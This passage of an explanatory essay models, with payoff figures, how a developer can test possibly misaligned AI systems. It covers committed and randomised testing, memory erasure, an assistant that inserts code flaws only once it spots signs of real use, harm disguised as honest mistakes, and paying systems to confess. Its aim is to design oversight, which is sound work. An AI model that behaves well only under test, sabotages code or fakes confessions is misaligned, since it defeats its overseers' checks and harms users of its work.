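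She can't do this without commitment. If misaligned systems were worth deploying, she would deploy them whatever the tests showed, so they would have no reason to behave well. In this example she instead runs two tests and deploys only systems that behave well in both. A misaligned system behaves well half the time in each test, so it passes both a quarter of the time, and she breaks even on the misaligned systems that pass. Her payoff is 0.5.

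The next table gives the most she can approach with many tests.

| | $G=0.1$, $R=9$, with commitment | Without | $G=1$, $R=3$, with commitment | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System has no memory of earlier tests | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| System remembers earlier tests | 0.05 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If the system remembers, she can still keep it from knowing whether it is being tested by drawing the number of tests at random. Suppose, in the dangerous case, that she picks a number from 0 to 99. A misaligned system does best to choose the bad action at the first opportunity, so she catches it unless she drew zero. If she did draw zero, which happens one time in a hundred, she has to deploy the system untested, with an even chance that it is misaligned. She wouldn't want to do that, so she has to commit to the plan in advance. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, testing a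 system that remembers gains her nothing.

For a dangerous system, then, she needs only the screening effect, which she can get without any promise by erasing the system's memory. If she relied on discipline, she would have to release a system that she expects to misbehave a quarter of the time.

The model is about actions, and a readiness assessment could be one of them. A principal could plant flaws in dozens of systems, mix the real candidate in among them, and ask an AI adviser to assess them all. An adviser that wanted an early release would then have to risk getting caught to influence the decision on the real candidate. This method only covers the kinds of flaw she knows how to plant.

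### When the system can sometimes tell

The weak point is that tests have to look like real use, and models have already recognised some of them. Kovařík and colleagues show how much this matters with a coding assistant that goes through 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, 10,000 real uses. A misaligned assistant gets a payoff of 1 each time it slips a security flaw into real code and nothing for honest work.

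If the assistant can't tell tests from real use, it inserts a flaw about once in a thousand tasks. It has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it would insert about ten flaws in real use. Extra tests make it insert flaws less often, but they can't push its chance of passing below 37%, because in this version the assistant loses nothing by working honestly and can always become more careful.

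Suppose that 1% of real uses contain a sign that never appears in a test. In the same model, the assistant does best to work honestly until it sees such a sign. It then passes every test and inserts about 100 flaws, and adding more tests would not catch it. Without such signs, the expected number of flaws was about four, counting the assistants that failed testing.

Chen and colleagues find that tests need not be perfectly disguised as real use, as long as every clue a system might see also appears in tests with some minimum frequency. A principal with a limited budget may therefore gain more by copying the rare features of real use into her tests than by running additional ordinary tests.

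She also has to recognise bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned system would prefer harm that looks like an honest mistake, or that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues warn that a system may be less disciplined if it expects a successor with similar aims to get another chance after it fails. They also note that running a system repeatedly with altered memories might be unethical if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

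### Paying a system to be honest

A developer could offer a system something it values in return for revealing that it is misaligned or has a hidden flaw. For example, a foundation could spend money on the system's behalf, as long as the spending is harmless.

The first table gives a rough idea of how much a developer must offer a misaligned system for disclosing. A system that discloses gives up its chance of being deployed undetected, which is worth 2.03 to it with one test and 0.11 with ten. If it thinks there is an even chance that the developer will keep its promise, the offer has to be worth twice as much, or about 4.1 and 0.22. Good tests therefore reduce the offer needed. If the system could recognise every test, it would be sure of deployment and a gain of 9, so with the same even chance the offer would have to be worth 18.

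A system would have several reasons to doubt a developer's offer to pay it for disclosing information. The developer controls its training data and could fill it with false documents about past payments. The system can't go to court, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. It may forget the negotiation, while the developer keeps everything the system disclosed and could use it for retraining. A bigger offer makes up for some of this doubt, but an implausibly big one looks like a trick.

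The staged tests make this worse, because a system that has reason to think any situation might be staged will suspect the offer too. The developer could keep offers out of its tests, or honour the ones it makes there. It could also hand the money in advance to independent trustees with a legal duty to represent the system's interests, and pay part of it quickly. The trustees could pay the rest years later, when better tools may show whether the system kept its side of the deal, though this appeals only to a system willing to wait.

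If the developer pays for confessions without requiring evidence, a system with nothing to hide gains by making one up. The developer should therefore pay most for evidence it can check, such as a flaw its engineers can reproduce. A misaligned system may have no evidence beyond its own word, so a small payment for an unproven admission could still be worthwhile if it prompts a closer look. Offering payment doesn't help if a system doesn't know its own flaws, and a system that learned in training to please may confess because the developer seems to hope for a confession.
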